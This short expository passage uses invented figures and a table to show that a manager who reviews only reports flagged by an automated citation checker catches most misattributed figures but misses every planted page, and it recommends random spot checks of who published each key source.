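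The invented figures below show what is at stake. Suppose the manager opens the links in 30% of reports. When she does, she spots a misattributed figure 90% of the time and a planted page 20% of the time, by looking into who published it. A checker flags 80% of misattributed figures and no planted pages, and she follows up every flag successfully:

| Arrangement | Misattributed figures caught (of 100) | Planted pages caught (of 100) |
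|---|---|---|
| No checker | 27 | 6 |
| Checker, and she still opens links in 30% of the reports it passes | 85 | 6 |
| Checker, and she opens links only in flagged reports | 80 | 0 |

The checker roughly triples the number of misattributed figures she catches, whether or not she keeps looking herself. If she stops, she catches only five fewer of those figures but misses every planted page, unless a false alarm on another citation happens to lead her to one. She can keep most of the benefit by picking some approved reports at random and finding out who published each important source, which the checker does not do.
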